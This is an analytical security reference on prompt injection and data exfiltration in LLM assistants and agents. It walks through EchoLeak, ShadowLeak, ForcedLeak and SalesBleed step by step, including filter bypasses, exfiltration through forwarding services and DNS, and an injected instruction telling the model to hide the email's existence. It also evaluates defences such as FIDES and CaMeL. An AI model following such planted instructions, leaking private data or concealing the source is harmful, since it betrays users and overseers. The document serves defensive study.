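An approved domain can also change hands. Agentforce had a policy against images from untrusted sources, but in 2025 the policy still listed as trusted a domain whose registration had expired. Willison (2025) recounts that researchers registered the domain and received customer data in their server's logs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives this flaw, ForcedLeak, a severity of 9.4. Salesforce corrected the policy and then added the trusted-address filter.

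With an allow-list, deleting everything after the question mark in a picture's address blocks the simplest leak, but an attacker can still use the choice of picture as a signal. If the attacker can read the logs of an approved host with ten pictures, the model's choice of one can reveal a digit, and four such choices can reveal a four-digit number. In general, a choice among n addresses reveals up to log₂ n bits, which is about 3.3 bits for ten addresses.

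The safest list contains only servers that the company runs itself and that neither forward requests nor store strangers' files, but this list also blocks useful pictures. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports Zenity's observation that such hard limits can reliably stop some attacks but vendors often relax them. Maria's assistant could show outside pictures as links with the full address visible and load them only when she clicks. The company's server shouldn't fetch them automatically, because its request would send the same data.

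### Misleading text and terminals

A link's visible text can differ from its destination. Maria might click "Track your repair" and arrive at a fake login page, even though no script ran and the browser sent nothing automatically. The renderer can help by showing the destination next to the link, but not much if the answer tells her to phone a false number, since that is ordinary text.

An attacker who controls part of the display can make a deception more convincing. Check Point's pop-up, for example, could show a fake ChatGPT update to persuade the user to download malware. The user still had to click, but the message appeared to come from a program they trusted.

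A terminal, the text window where developers type commands, has a different problem because it interprets some character sequences, called ANSI escape sequences, as instructions to change colours, move the cursor or erase a line. Some terminals also accept sequences that copy text to the clipboard.

Suppose a developer at Maria's company uses a coding assistant that prints the model's output to the terminal unchanged. Before the developer approves a command, escape sequences in the output could move the cursor back and cover that command with a harmless one, without the developer clicking anything. Another sequence could change the clipboard and do harm later, when the developer pastes what they think they copied.

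The assistant should remove every control character except line breaks and tabs from model output, then add its own colours. It should do the same with tool results, since a log file can contain escape sequences that the model never wrote. HTML escaping doesn't stop these sequences, because they don't need angle brackets.

Plain text can also be unsafe outside a terminal. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* describes programs that return raw text as much less exposed than web pages with remote images, but warns that a code editor or ticket system may still fetch a URL in the text. The developer therefore has to find out where the text goes after the assistant displays it.

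### ShadowLeak: data that left without a display

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that leaks data through a web address without involving the renderer. It targets Deep Research, an agent that reads websites and connected accounts and then writes a report. The attacker sends the victim an email with hidden instructions. When the victim later asks the agent to research their inbox, the agent reads that email along with a genuine one from the HR department, then opens a web address that contains an employee's name and home address.

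The agent's browsing tool made this request from OpenAI's servers. The victim's browser sent nothing to the attacker, nothing appeared on the screen, and the employer's network monitoring couldn't detect the leak. A change to the renderer would not have stopped ShadowLeak, so the vulnerability belongs to the tool orchestrator. Radware found that ChatGPT limited images to certain domains but had no comparable limit on the addresses the agent could open.

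The attack took several attempts to develop. The agent refused plain requests to send personal data, and it searched for information about a suspicious address instead of opening it. The final version worked every time in repeated tests. It got the model to encode the data first, so that later checks received only a harmless-looking string. Limiting where the agent could send data would have stopped the attack regardless of the encoding. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

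### SalesBleed: data in a domain name

SalesBleed, which Zenity Labs disclosed on 24 September 2026, is harder to assign to one component. An attacker could submit hidden instructions through Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that saves enquiries from a public web form as customer records. Agentforce followed those instructions when an employee later asked it to process the record. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that the attacker could then extract company names and deal sizes through DNS, despite the trusted-address filter.

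A DNS lookup can leak data because the domain name itself can contain private text. Before a browser can contact a server, it has to look up the server's IP address, and that query eventually reaches the name server responsible for the domain. If the attacker runs that name server, they can read the full name in its log, even if the browser never loads the page. A name can be up to 253 characters long, which is enough for a company name and a deal size but not for a long document.

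Poireault doesn't identify the component that made the DNS lookups. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, describes two ways the data could get out but doesn't mention DNS. In one, Agentforce put the data in an image address and the employee's browser requested it. In the other, Slack requested a link to build a preview. Both the browser and Slack have to look up a domain name before connecting to it, so the lookups most likely came from the employee's browser in the first case and Slack's servers in the second. This is an inference from combining the two accounts.

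The image leak is therefore a renderer vulnerability. The trusted-address filter mishandled some domain endings and special character sequences, so a dangerous address reached the browser. Agentforce could show the employee a message that it had blocked the content, even though the data had already leaked.

The Slack leak involved more than one zone. The message reached Slack through a tool call, and Slack's software then fetched the link to preview it. Salesforce could prevent the leak without any change to Slack by removing the link before posting or by switching off the preview.

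A leak through DNS can start outside the renderer. *Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026) demonstrated DNS tunnelling, which hides data in DNS lookups, from the sandbox of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents. Software on a server made those lookups, with no browser involved.

SalesBleed also included a problem that didn't require stolen data. Agentforce could reply in a Slack thread without asking the employee for approval or clearly showing who had started the action. An outsider could use this to post phishing messages that seemed to come from a trusted colleague's tool. The unclear attribution was a display flaw, separate from the missing approval, which was a flaw in how Agentforce carried out actions.

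Salesforce fixed the filter on 18 August. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, reports that Zenity Labs confirmed this fix on 19 August, the display of the responsible user on 20 August, and all the repairs, including required approval, on 21 September. SalesBleed has no CVE number, and there is no public evidence that anyone exploited it.

### Why output handling fell on OWASP's list

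OWASP groups most of these flaws under improper output handling. The category fell from fifth in the 2025 list to tenth in the 2026 list, the largest drop of any category. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that the category's scope grew at the same time to explicitly include terminals and code editors that act on ANSI escape sequences, and renderers that automatically fetch content.

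Invicti, which sells security testing software, attributes output handling's fall in the ranking to greater urgency in the categories above it, not to a smaller risk from output handling. The positions only partly support this. All five categories that were below output handling in 2025 are now above it, but only three of them rose. Vector and embedding weaknesses, one of the other two, fell from eighth to ninth with no change in scope. A ranking is relative, so it can't show whether the danger from output handling grew or shrank.

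Better repair could explain some of the fall. Escaping is well understood, and many web frameworks now do it by default, which should make simple script injection rarer. There is less evidence of progress on automatic requests. Salesforce fixed an image leak in 2025, and researchers got past the new protection the following year. On 3 December, a year and a half after EchoLeak, Simonovich (2026) disclosed in *ReLeak* three more ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking anything. Leaks from Copilot don't have to pass through the renderer, but these disclosures give little reason to think that vendors have solved the wider problem.

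Differences in classification are at least as plausible an explanation. SalesBleed involved prompt injection, an agent with broad access, the disclosure of private data and a faulty display filter. An analyst choosing one category could reasonably pick any of the top three, and the incident would then not count as output handling. It also has no CVE number, which makes it easier to miss altogether, since OWASP combined a practitioner vote with incidents from public vulnerability databases.

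The category's wider scope should have raised its ranking, because more kinds of flaw now qualify. Its fall suggests that practitioners' attention has moved to agents and their tools. Invicti gives only the combined position for output handling, so it isn't clear whether the vote or the incident data lowered it. On this evidence, the fall probably reflects changing priorities and overlapping categories more than safer renderers.

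## How one attack passes through several zones

Like SalesBleed, the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot got past several parts of the software, but it is the better one to study because its discoverers published every step. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how an outsider could steal data from an employee's Copilot session by sending a single email. Ravia heads Aim Labs, the group that found the flaw, which is now part of the security company Cato Networks. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) later analysed the attack from public material without reproducing it.

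### From an email to the attacker's server

The attacker first needs Copilot to retrieve the email. Aim Labs wrote a long email with sections on subjects that employees often ask about, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the same instructions in each section. A question about any of these subjects could then bring the instructions into the prompt. Aim Labs had also considered changing random characters in copies of one text, so that the copies would be far apart in the index but the model could still read them. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7. Aim Labs didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so it chose the simpler method of covering several subjects, which worked.

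A Microsoft classifier checked each email for injected instructions before it reached the model. Aim Labs addressed its instructions to the email's recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let the message through. The context window then held the attacker's instructions beside the employee's files and messages. The instructions told the model to pick the most sensitive information there and write it into a web address.

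Copilot's filter removed outside addresses from answers only if they used the most common Markdown notation. Markdown also lets a writer put the address on a separate line and refer to it by a label, and the filter missed that form for both links and images. A link leaked data only if the employee clicked it, but an image leaked data without a click.

The page's content security policy still blocked images from the attacker's server, but its approved domains included Microsoft services that fetch other web pages on request. The first service the researchers found, in SharePoint, worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A second, in Teams, didn't require this. The browser requested an "image" from Teams, and Teams passed the private data on in a request to the attacker's server. The email also included an instruction to its reader never to mention the email,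 so Copilot's answer didn't refer to it.

| Zone | What it did as designed | What it failed to check | Change that would have stopped the attack there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever and index | found passages that matched the question | whether an outsider's text belonged beside internal documents | use outside email only when the employee asks for it |
| Access-control filter | confirmed that the employee could read the email and the documents | whose instructions would act on the documents | keep the email out of any prompt that holds documents its sender may not read |
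| Prompt builder | ran the classifier and joined the passages | whether text addressed to a person would also steer the model | send the email to a separate model instance that sees no private documents |
| Renderer (address filter) | removed outside addresses in the common notation | the second notation | convert the answer to HTML first, then remove outside addresses |
| Renderer (security policy) | allowed images only from approved domains | whether an approved domain would forward a request | take forwarding services off the list |

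The last change stops the version of the attack that needs no click, but it does not remove the clickable link. The attack worked without a failure in the tool orchestrator or the workflow engine. It relied on the Teams service to forward the data, but that service belongs to a different product.

Reddy and Gujral also chart which defences would stop which steps. In the chart, they mark a default of using only internal sources as failing to stop the final leak, but in the text they write that EchoLeak fails if Copilot never uses unknown senders' emails to answer questions about internal projects. The text is right about this attack, since without the email the model never receives the attacker's instructions. They ran no experiments, so the chart is based only on reasoning.

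### Repair, severity and harm

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began fixing it in April and finished in May, working on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Labs and Microsoft disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June 2025, the same day its CVE entry, CVE-2025-32711, appeared.

GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), a public copy of that entry, shows two severity scores, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US vulnerability database. Both assume an attacker who works over the network, has no account and needs no action from the victim, which gives an exploitability value of 3.9. They differ on impact:

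US database: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5

Microsoft: 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.3

Microsoft counted a small loss of integrity as well as the loss of confidentiality. It also judged that the attack's scope had changed, meaning a flaw in one component did harm under another component's authority. A changed scope raises the impact value and applies the 1.08 multiplier. The US database lists the scope as unchanged. Much of the difference between "high" and "critical" therefore comes from a disagreement about which components the attack involved.

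Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers, and GCVE lists no known exploitation. This is credible because a leak that required no click had to pass through Microsoft's own services, where the company could look for it. Neither source explains how Microsoft checked.

### Three answers to where the flaw was

The obvious place to look for a flaw is where the untrusted text entered. In EchoLeak, that was the retriever and index, which accepted an outsider's email and supplied it in response to an internal question. Another place to look is where the harm occurred. That was outside Copilot, because the private data stayed inside Microsoft's systems until Teams sent it to the attacker's server.

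The third test is to find the least disruptive repair that blocks the whole attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) offers a useful concept for this, the cut set, which is a set of controls that together block every path to the harm. Aim Labs published three paths out of Copilot: a link that the employee clicks, an image fetched through SharePoint, and an image fetched through Teams. Removing Teams from the approved domains blocks only the third. All three used the second Markdown notation, so an address filter that recognised it would block them all. Keeping outside email out of the prompt would also block them all, but Copilot could not then answer many ordinary questions. The least disruptive repair was therefore probably in the renderer.

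For ordinary flaws, the three tests usually identify the same zone. In Langflow's public workflows, a stranger's code entered through the workflow engine and ran there, and the flaw had to be fixed there. The tests identify different zones when a model carries text from one zone to another, because the zone that accepts the text may not be the one that acts on it.

Saying that a flaw is "in" a zone therefore mainly means that it should be repaired there, and the right place depends on the goal. An email that could no longer leak data could still make Copilot mislead the employee. Preventing that too would take more than a better address filter, and the easiest repair may then be in the retriever. The answer also depends on who can make the repair. Ravia knows of no administrator setting that would have prevented EchoLeak, so a customer could not have repaired it in any zone.

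The other two tests are still useful for other tasks. A team looking for the next attack should start where outside text enters, since the same email could carry other instructions. To investigate a suspected leak, a team should start where data leaves, because a log there would record it. The later Copilot leaks that Simonovich found suggest that Microsoft had good reason to do more than repair the filter.

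### The lethal trifecta and the scope violation

Willison (2025), in a note also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains the attack with the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. In Copilot, these were the employee's files, the attacker's email and the automatic image request.

The trifecta explains why so many products have had similar leaks, and it applies however the attacker words the email. It also suggests removing one of the three conditions as a fix. However, a developer may not know every route by which data can leave. Microsoft had closed the obvious ones, but the researchers found another in Teams. The trifecta also covers only data theft, so it doesn't cover a hidden instruction that makes Maria's assistant delete a ticket, which requires neither private data nor a way to send it out.

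Aim Labs coined the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. Ravia compares this with a setuid program on Unix, which runs with its owner's rights instead of those of the person who starts it. The model acts as a confused deputy within a single prompt, because it uses its right to read the employee's files on behalf of the email's sender, who has no such right.

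The term names a step missing from the trifecta: one author's text takes control of another's data. Ravia argues that specific names lead to specific defences. For example, "buffer overflow" covers many memory errors, while the narrower "stack overflow" led to stack canaries, values that reveal when an attack has overwritten part of memory. Aim Labs sells protection against scope violations, so it has a commercial interest in the new category. The definition omits how the data leaves, and "explicit consent" is hard to apply. For example, if Maria asks whether the supplier's quotation matches her contract, she wants the model to use private data because of something in an outsider's email.

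Willison objects that the pattern isn't new and doesn't need a name, because models have never been able to take the source of a token into account. He is right about the cause, but a name for the forbidden relationship is useful if ordinary code can check for it. That check requires a record of where each piece of data came from and who may read it.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches such a record, or label, to every piece of data and computes the label of anything the software derives from it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied this at Microsoft in a system called FIDES. Each label has an integrity part, trusted or untrusted, and a list of permitted readers. If a model produces z from x and y, then z is untrusted if either source is, and

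readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose Maria and the supplier may read the supplier's email, and Maria and Tom may read a rival's quotation. Only Maria may then read a summary of both. This system keeps that restriction through every later step, unlike the prompt builder, which loses the source of each passage.

FIDES checks two rules before a tool runs. The decision to take an action with consequences, such as a payment, must be made without untrusted text. A tool may send data only to people on the list of those allowed to read it. The second rule limits what an attacker can steal through an injection, but doesn't stop the injection itself.

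Applied simply, these rules would make the assistant nearly useless, because one outside email would make the whole conversation untrusted and block every later action. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the planning model only their names, so the model can pass a variable to a tool without reading its contents. A quarantined model without tools can also answer a question about the contents, as in Brauchler's two-model design. A yes-or-no answer gives the attacker control of only one bit, so a company may accept it where it would reject free text.

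Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The completion figures below are averages over the benchmark's four office and travel settings.

| Planner | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 84.3 |
| Basic with rules | 0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES without rules | 21 | 60.6 |
| FIDES with rules | 0 | 50.0 |

The rules stopped the attacks, and the hidden variables recovered some of the lost usefulness. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic planner under the same rules grew from 8 to 16 points. Many of the remaining failures were by design, because the tasks required the agent to follow instructions in files that the rules treated as untrusted.

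The zeros depend on how the researchers set up the test. They marked a field as untrusted if an attack in the benchmark used it, but a real company couldn't know in advance which fields attackers would use. They also excluded attacks that only changed the text of an answer. FIDES doesn't prevent leaks through the choice or order of permitted tool calls. The tested version checked only tool calls and treated answers to the user as harmless, so it would have missed EchoLeak, which sent data out in an answer. Costa and colleagues note that the rules can also cover answers, and a product that displays images would need that.

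A successor, PRUDENTIA, makes the planner aware of the rules. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to labelled systems. Those tests counted a blocked action as a failure but let the undefended agent act freely, although real products ask a person to approve such actions. The researchers therefore measured the share of tasks each agent could finish without approval. With the model o3-mini, the basic agent finished 24.3 percent, FIDES 50.1 percent and PRUDENTIA 59.1 percent.

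PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to approve a piece of data instead of each action. If an email lists ten jobs, one approval of the email replaces ten approvals of separate calls. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals for the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, though it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2 against 75.7 percent). The tests didn't measure the risk of a wrong approval, because they assumed that people make the right decision. If Maria approves an email without noticing a line in white text, that line becomes trusted too. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists newer systems such as NeuroTaint and Agent-Sentry, which track how untrusted sources influence a model's output or a tool's arguments.

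### Planning before reading

FIDES's planner can look inside a variable, but is then subject to restrictions. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is stricter. Its planning model receives only the user's request and tool descriptions, and writes a complete program before any part of the system reads outside text. For Maria's question, the program might have three steps.

1. Fetch the supplier's latest email about Leeds and store it in a variable.
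2. Have a quarantined model answer whether the fault persists, yes or no.
3. If yes, open a ticket with a fixed summary.

A special interpreter runs the program, tracks each value's origin and permitted readers, and checks the company's rules before every tool call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity. The supplier's email can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add new ones.

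CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks under attack with no successful injection in its threat model, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. An undefended system completed 84 percent. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens, and it was much slower than lighter defences in tests for *ToolFence* (2026). The planner also needs the format of every tool's result in advance, because it writes the code that processes those results without access to them.

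The CaMeL paper reports two side channels in the system. In one, data leaks through indirect dependencies, where a private value affects what the program does without appearing in any argument. In the other, the attacker triggers an error that reveals information. The paper excludes attacks that only change text, such as a misleading summary, from its scope.

The guarantee fails when several CaMeL agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three of them, one to coordinate, one to query a database and one to send messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be posted on Slack, and the database contained a hidden instruction to email the data elsewhere. The coordinator and the database agent kept to their plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its message to the messaging agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and added an email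 to its plan. The researchers call this boundary laundering because the hand-off turns untrusted data into a trusted instruction.

Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects anything in it that depends on a tool's result. The other carries labeled data that the receiving agent's planner can't read. Across five models, each tested on 949 cases, the average attack success rate was 12.9 percent without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with separate CaMeL agents and zero with multi-CaMeL.

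These averages mostly reflect older models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1 percent of the time against GPT-4.1 but 1.5 percent against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate of the two newer models by 13.4 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 0.85. A company using these models would therefore complete noticeably fewer tasks while stopping very few additional known attacks. That may be worthwhile for payments or medical records, where a new attack could do serious damage, but probably not for summarising public web pages.

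### Forbidding dangerous combinations

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the conditions under which it is enough to block dangerous tools once an agent reads untrusted text. The proof compares a real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and restrictions, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that the reference agent wouldn't also reveal.

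Consider a calendar assistant that sends its owner's free times to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker who injects an instruction to send the free times gains nothing, because an ordinary meeting request would have produced them. But if the injected instruction makes the assistant send a password reset code, the attack leaks something an ordinary request would not have revealed. A rule against sending any private data would forbid both, but the assistant could then no longer share the free times people need to schedule meetings.

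The main result, the fence theorem, covers agents that fix their plan before they read anything untrusted. Such an agent is relatively secure if, by the first untrusted read, the software has withdrawn every tool that an injection could call, and it never restores any. If the agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then loses the ability to send messages, it can leak the secret before losing that ability. Withdrawing the ability between the two reads is still too late to protect private data already in memory.

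The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single call and that the model's timing doesn't depend on secrets. It doesn't cover multi-agent systems, harmful actions that leak nothing, or agents whose model chooses each call during the run. It also doesn't measure usefulness, since software that blocks every call would satisfy it.

How much the fence reduces the agent's usefulness depends on the task. Copilot could have stopped EchoLeak by not displaying outside images or links in any answer that drew on outside email, and employees would hardly have missed them. This works only if the developers count the browser's image request as one of the agent's abilities. Maria's request, however, is to open a ticket after reading the supplier's email, so a fence would block the task itself. Her approval can make the tool available again, but Dongol shows that if she approves only its use and not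 the exact content, an injected call can use up her approval before the legitimate call is made.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same principle, that untrusted input must not be able to trigger harmful actions, and describes six ways to build an agent that follows it.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do | What the assistant gives up |
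|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | the model picks from fixed actions and never sees the results | pick a wrong action, if it is in the user's request | using a result to decide what comes next |
| Plan, then execute | the model fixes the list of tool calls before it reads outside text | change the content of a planned call, such as an email's text | adapting the plan |
| Map-reduce | a separate model instance reads each document and returns a restricted value | misclassify its own document | free comparison between documents |
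| Dual LLM | one model plans, and another without tools reads | corrupt the value that the reader returns | planning from the full text |
| Code, then execute | the model writes a program, as in CaMeL | change values inside the program | handling cases the program didn't foresee |
| Context minimisation | the software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | influence the first action | details of the request that the reply might need |

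The patterns suit different jobs. An agent looking for this month's invoices, for example, can run a separate model instance on each file and let it answer only whether that file is an invoice. An attacker can then use a malicious file to get a false match, but a fake invoice would have done the same. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten such applications but don't measure attack or completion rates. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can give reliable guarantees, so each pattern limits what the agent can do to make it safer.

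### Why failure rates can't simply be multiplied

A developer might object that an application with enough ordinary defences doesn't need this redesign. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the arithmetic behind that view. If layers fail independently and layer i misses a share mᵢ of attacks, the share that gets past every layer is the product of the mᵢ. Three such layers that each miss 10 percent would let through one attack in a thousand.

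EchoLeak shows why this can be far too optimistic. Copilot had a classifier, an address filter and a content security policy, and a single email got past all three. Aim Labs found a way past each defence in turn and combined them. Once an attacker has done that, each layer's miss rate for that email is close to 1, and so is the product. The checks on links and on images also both missed the same notation.

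Layers can fail together even when nobody has studied them one by one. For two layers, the chance that both miss is

P = m₁m₂ + φ √(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂))

where φ is the correlation between their failures. If each misses 10 percent and the failures are independent, both miss 1 percent of attacks. With φ = 0.5, both miss 5.5 percent. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier study of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules, in which φ lay between 0.30 and 0.75 for all 15 measurable pairs of defences.

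The cause of these correlations is less clear. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which also studied jailbreaks, found that much of the association disappeared after accounting for how easily the undefended model gave in to each request. Some requests may be hard for every defence, even if the defences work differently. Whatever the cause, the failure rate calculated from separate tests was lower than the real rate for the assembled defences whenever the data allowed a clear comparison. Neither study measured injections into agents, so the exact figures may not apply to them. But *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that one injected text can fool a model and its detector together, and Matsuoka warns that failures also coincide when a company deploys the same agent in many places.

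The layers are still worth keeping. The content security policy forced Aim Labs to search through Microsoft's services for a way around it, and without the Teams service the attack would have needed the employee's cooperation. A developer should test the whole set of defences against someone who knows how they work, instead of multiplying published rates. Combining defences that fail for different reasons also helps, such as a classifier, which an attacker can get past with the right wording, and a content security policy, which doesn't depend on wording.

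Defences outside the model need the same kind of test, because most of their results come from fixed sets of attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* tested Progent, which checks every tool call against rules about permitted actions. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8 to 4.2 percent on a small model, and an attack written specifically to defeat it succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time. Task completion under attack also fell, from 45.2 to 27.1 percent. The result is encouraging but limited. The tailored attack may have failed because its milder wording was less persuasive to the agent, and the test did not include any attempt to do harm using only the actions that Progent allowed.

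## What vulnerability records show about where flaws lie

EchoLeak and the other cases show how each zone can fail, but not how often. Several groups have tried to count flaws using public vulnerability databases. Their results appear contradictory because the groups collected different records and sorted them in different ways.

### Flaws that need the model

For each flaw they studied, Ma and colleagues asked whether an attack could succeed without the model. If the attack needs the model, they call the flaw an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability, which is the same as a model-mediated flaw. Other flaws in LLM software are ordinary software flaws.

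To tell model-mediated flaws from ordinary ones, the researchers traced each attack from the attacker's input to the sink. A model can take part in three ways: it writes code or a query that the application then runs, it chooses a tool or the tool's arguments, or it produces text that later code displays or parses unsafely. LangChain's calculator had a model-mediated flaw, because the attacker needed the model to write the malicious program. Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used library for running models, had an ordinary flaw. A crafted model file could run code while the library was loading it, before the model had produced any text.

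Switching models can change the risk from a model-mediated flaw, as in the TicketOracle tests, but not the risk from an ordinary flaw.

Ma and colleagues started with 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a site that pays people to find flaws in AI software. They searched three vulnerability databases for these components and got 3,790 matches, or 2,888 different flaws after removing duplicates. Five researchers labelled the flaws independently, then discussed their disagreements. They left a flaw out of the model-mediated group if the evidence was insufficient.

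Only 41 flaws needed the model. Another 75 were ordinary flaws in LLM software, and the researchers judged the remaining 2,772 to be unrelated to LLMs. Huntr's list includes general machine-learning libraries and even basic computing frameworks, so the share of model-mediated flaws depends heavily on the comparison:

41 / 2,888 ≈ 1.4 percent of all the flaws

41 / 116 ≈ 35 percent of the flaws related to LLMs

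The 1.4 percent figure probably understates how common model-mediated flaws are in LLM applications. The 35 percent figure may be too high, because LLM applications also use general libraries whose flaws the researchers counted as unrelated. Ma and colleagues also report that only 11 of 1,229 flaws in an earlier dataset needed the model. This low share is unsurprising because the dataset goes back to 2008, long before anyone built LLM applications.

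### Where the 41 flaws fall

Ma and colleagues sorted the 41 flaws by what happened to the model's output. The zone column was added for this reference.

| What happened to the model's output | Flaws | Zone |
|---|---|---|
| The application ran it as code or an expression | 20 | tool orchestrator |
| The application ran it as a database query | 7 | tool orchestrator |
| It selected a tool or supplied the tool's arguments | 7 | tool orchestrator |
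| The application displayed it unsafely | 4 | renderer |
| The application parsed or dispatched it unsafely | 3 | tool orchestrator |

About 37 of the 41 flaws therefore belong to the tool orchestrator and four to the renderer. The first number is approximate because some categories could fit more than one component. For example, an application may run a query to find material for an answer, which makes the query part of retrieval. But even if all seven query flaws belonged to the retriever, the orchestrator would still have 30.

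No flaws fall in the prompt builder, the access-control filter or the workflow engine, but this doesn't show that those zones are safer, because all five categories describe what happens after the model produces output. If a prompt builder lets an attacker's text pass as the user's and the model then writes a malicious query, the flaw counts as a query flaw. Ma and colleagues treat how an attacker tricks the model as a separate problem. When they tested repairs, they supplied fixed malicious outputs instead of running a live model.

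The counts are better evidence of where developers can repair a flaw. In LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, a query written by the model could make the database create files on the server. An AI repair agent tried to fix this by blocking dangerous words, but its patch also rejected harmless queries that used "attach" as a name. LlamaIndex's developers instead used the database's permission mechanism, which blocks the dangerous operation however the query is worded.

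A similar problem arose in ChuanhuChatGPT, a web interface for chat models that displayed unsafe HTML. The repair agent cleaned the text on one path to the screen but missed another. The developers' patch cleaned it at the point of display, which covered both paths. In both cases, the agent tried to filter the model's output earlier and failed, while the complete repair was at the sink. Across all tests, repair agents fixed an average of 25.8 percent of the model-mediated flaws, 10.8 percentage points below their rate for ordinary flaws in LLM software.

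### Two different severity gaps

Ma and colleagues found that 21 of the 41 flaws (51.2 percent) had a critical severity rating. They conclude that model-mediated flaws are more severe than others, but they describe the difference inconsistently in the abstract and the body of their paper.

| Comparison group | Gap in the abstract | Gap in the body |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flaws in LLM software | 15.5 | 28.8 |
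| Flaws in conventional software | 30.3 | 35.1 |

The gaps are in percentage points. The share of ordinary flaws in LLM software that are critical is 35.7 percent by the abstract's figures and 22.4 percent by the body's. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The two passages may use different comparison datasets, or one may contain an editing error. The paper also gives 15.5 as a difference in repair rates, so someone could have copied the wrong number into the abstract.

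The gap is in the same direction either way, but its size would be uncertain even without the discrepancy. If the 41 flaws were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval around the 51.2 percent share would be about 36 to 66 percent. The gap also doesn't show that involving a model makes a flaw worse, because nearly half of the 41 flaws let an attacker run code, which usually gets a high score in any program.

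### What GitHub's advisories describe

An advisory is a public notice that describes a flaw, names the affected versions and often gives a fix. Shifat and colleagues searched GitHub's advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for LLM-related words, such as the names of models and frameworks. They found 295 advisories covering 133 packages.

The researchers checked what each package does, because a keyword match doesn't prove that a package has much to do with LLMs. They found 84 packages, with 226 advisories, whose main purpose was running or coordinating LLMs. Another 16, with 34 advisories, were supporting software such as vector databases. The other 33 had little or no connection to LLMs, and the researchers set their 35 advisories aside.

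They then drew 100 of the remaining 260 advisories at random. Two people independently labelled each with one or more categories from OWASP's 2025 list. The two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Supply chain was the most common label, on 44 of the 100 advisories, followed by excessive agency on 20 and prompt injection on 18. The difference between the last two could easily be chance in a sample this size. Thirty-seven advisories had more than one label, and the most common pair was supply chain with excessive agency, on 12.

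The large share for supply chain is little help in locating flaws within an application. OWASP's category covers risks from components that someone else made. Every advisory in the sample concerns a package that other developers install, so the label can apply whatever the package does. If Maria's company installs a flawed package, it could be the company's retriever, tool orchestrator or renderer. The weaknesses under this label also varied widely, from command injection to missing logins.

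An earlier study has a similar limitation. For *Understanding Vulnerabilities in the Large Language Model Supply Chain*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 529 vulnerabilities from 2023 and 2024 in 75 components. According to Ma and colleagues, the dataset covers 28 weakness types and includes patches for 300 of the flaws (57 percent). Ma and colleagues object that researchers choose the flaws in such datasets by which project is affected. The totals therefore mix flaws that depend on the model with flaws that would be the same in any software.

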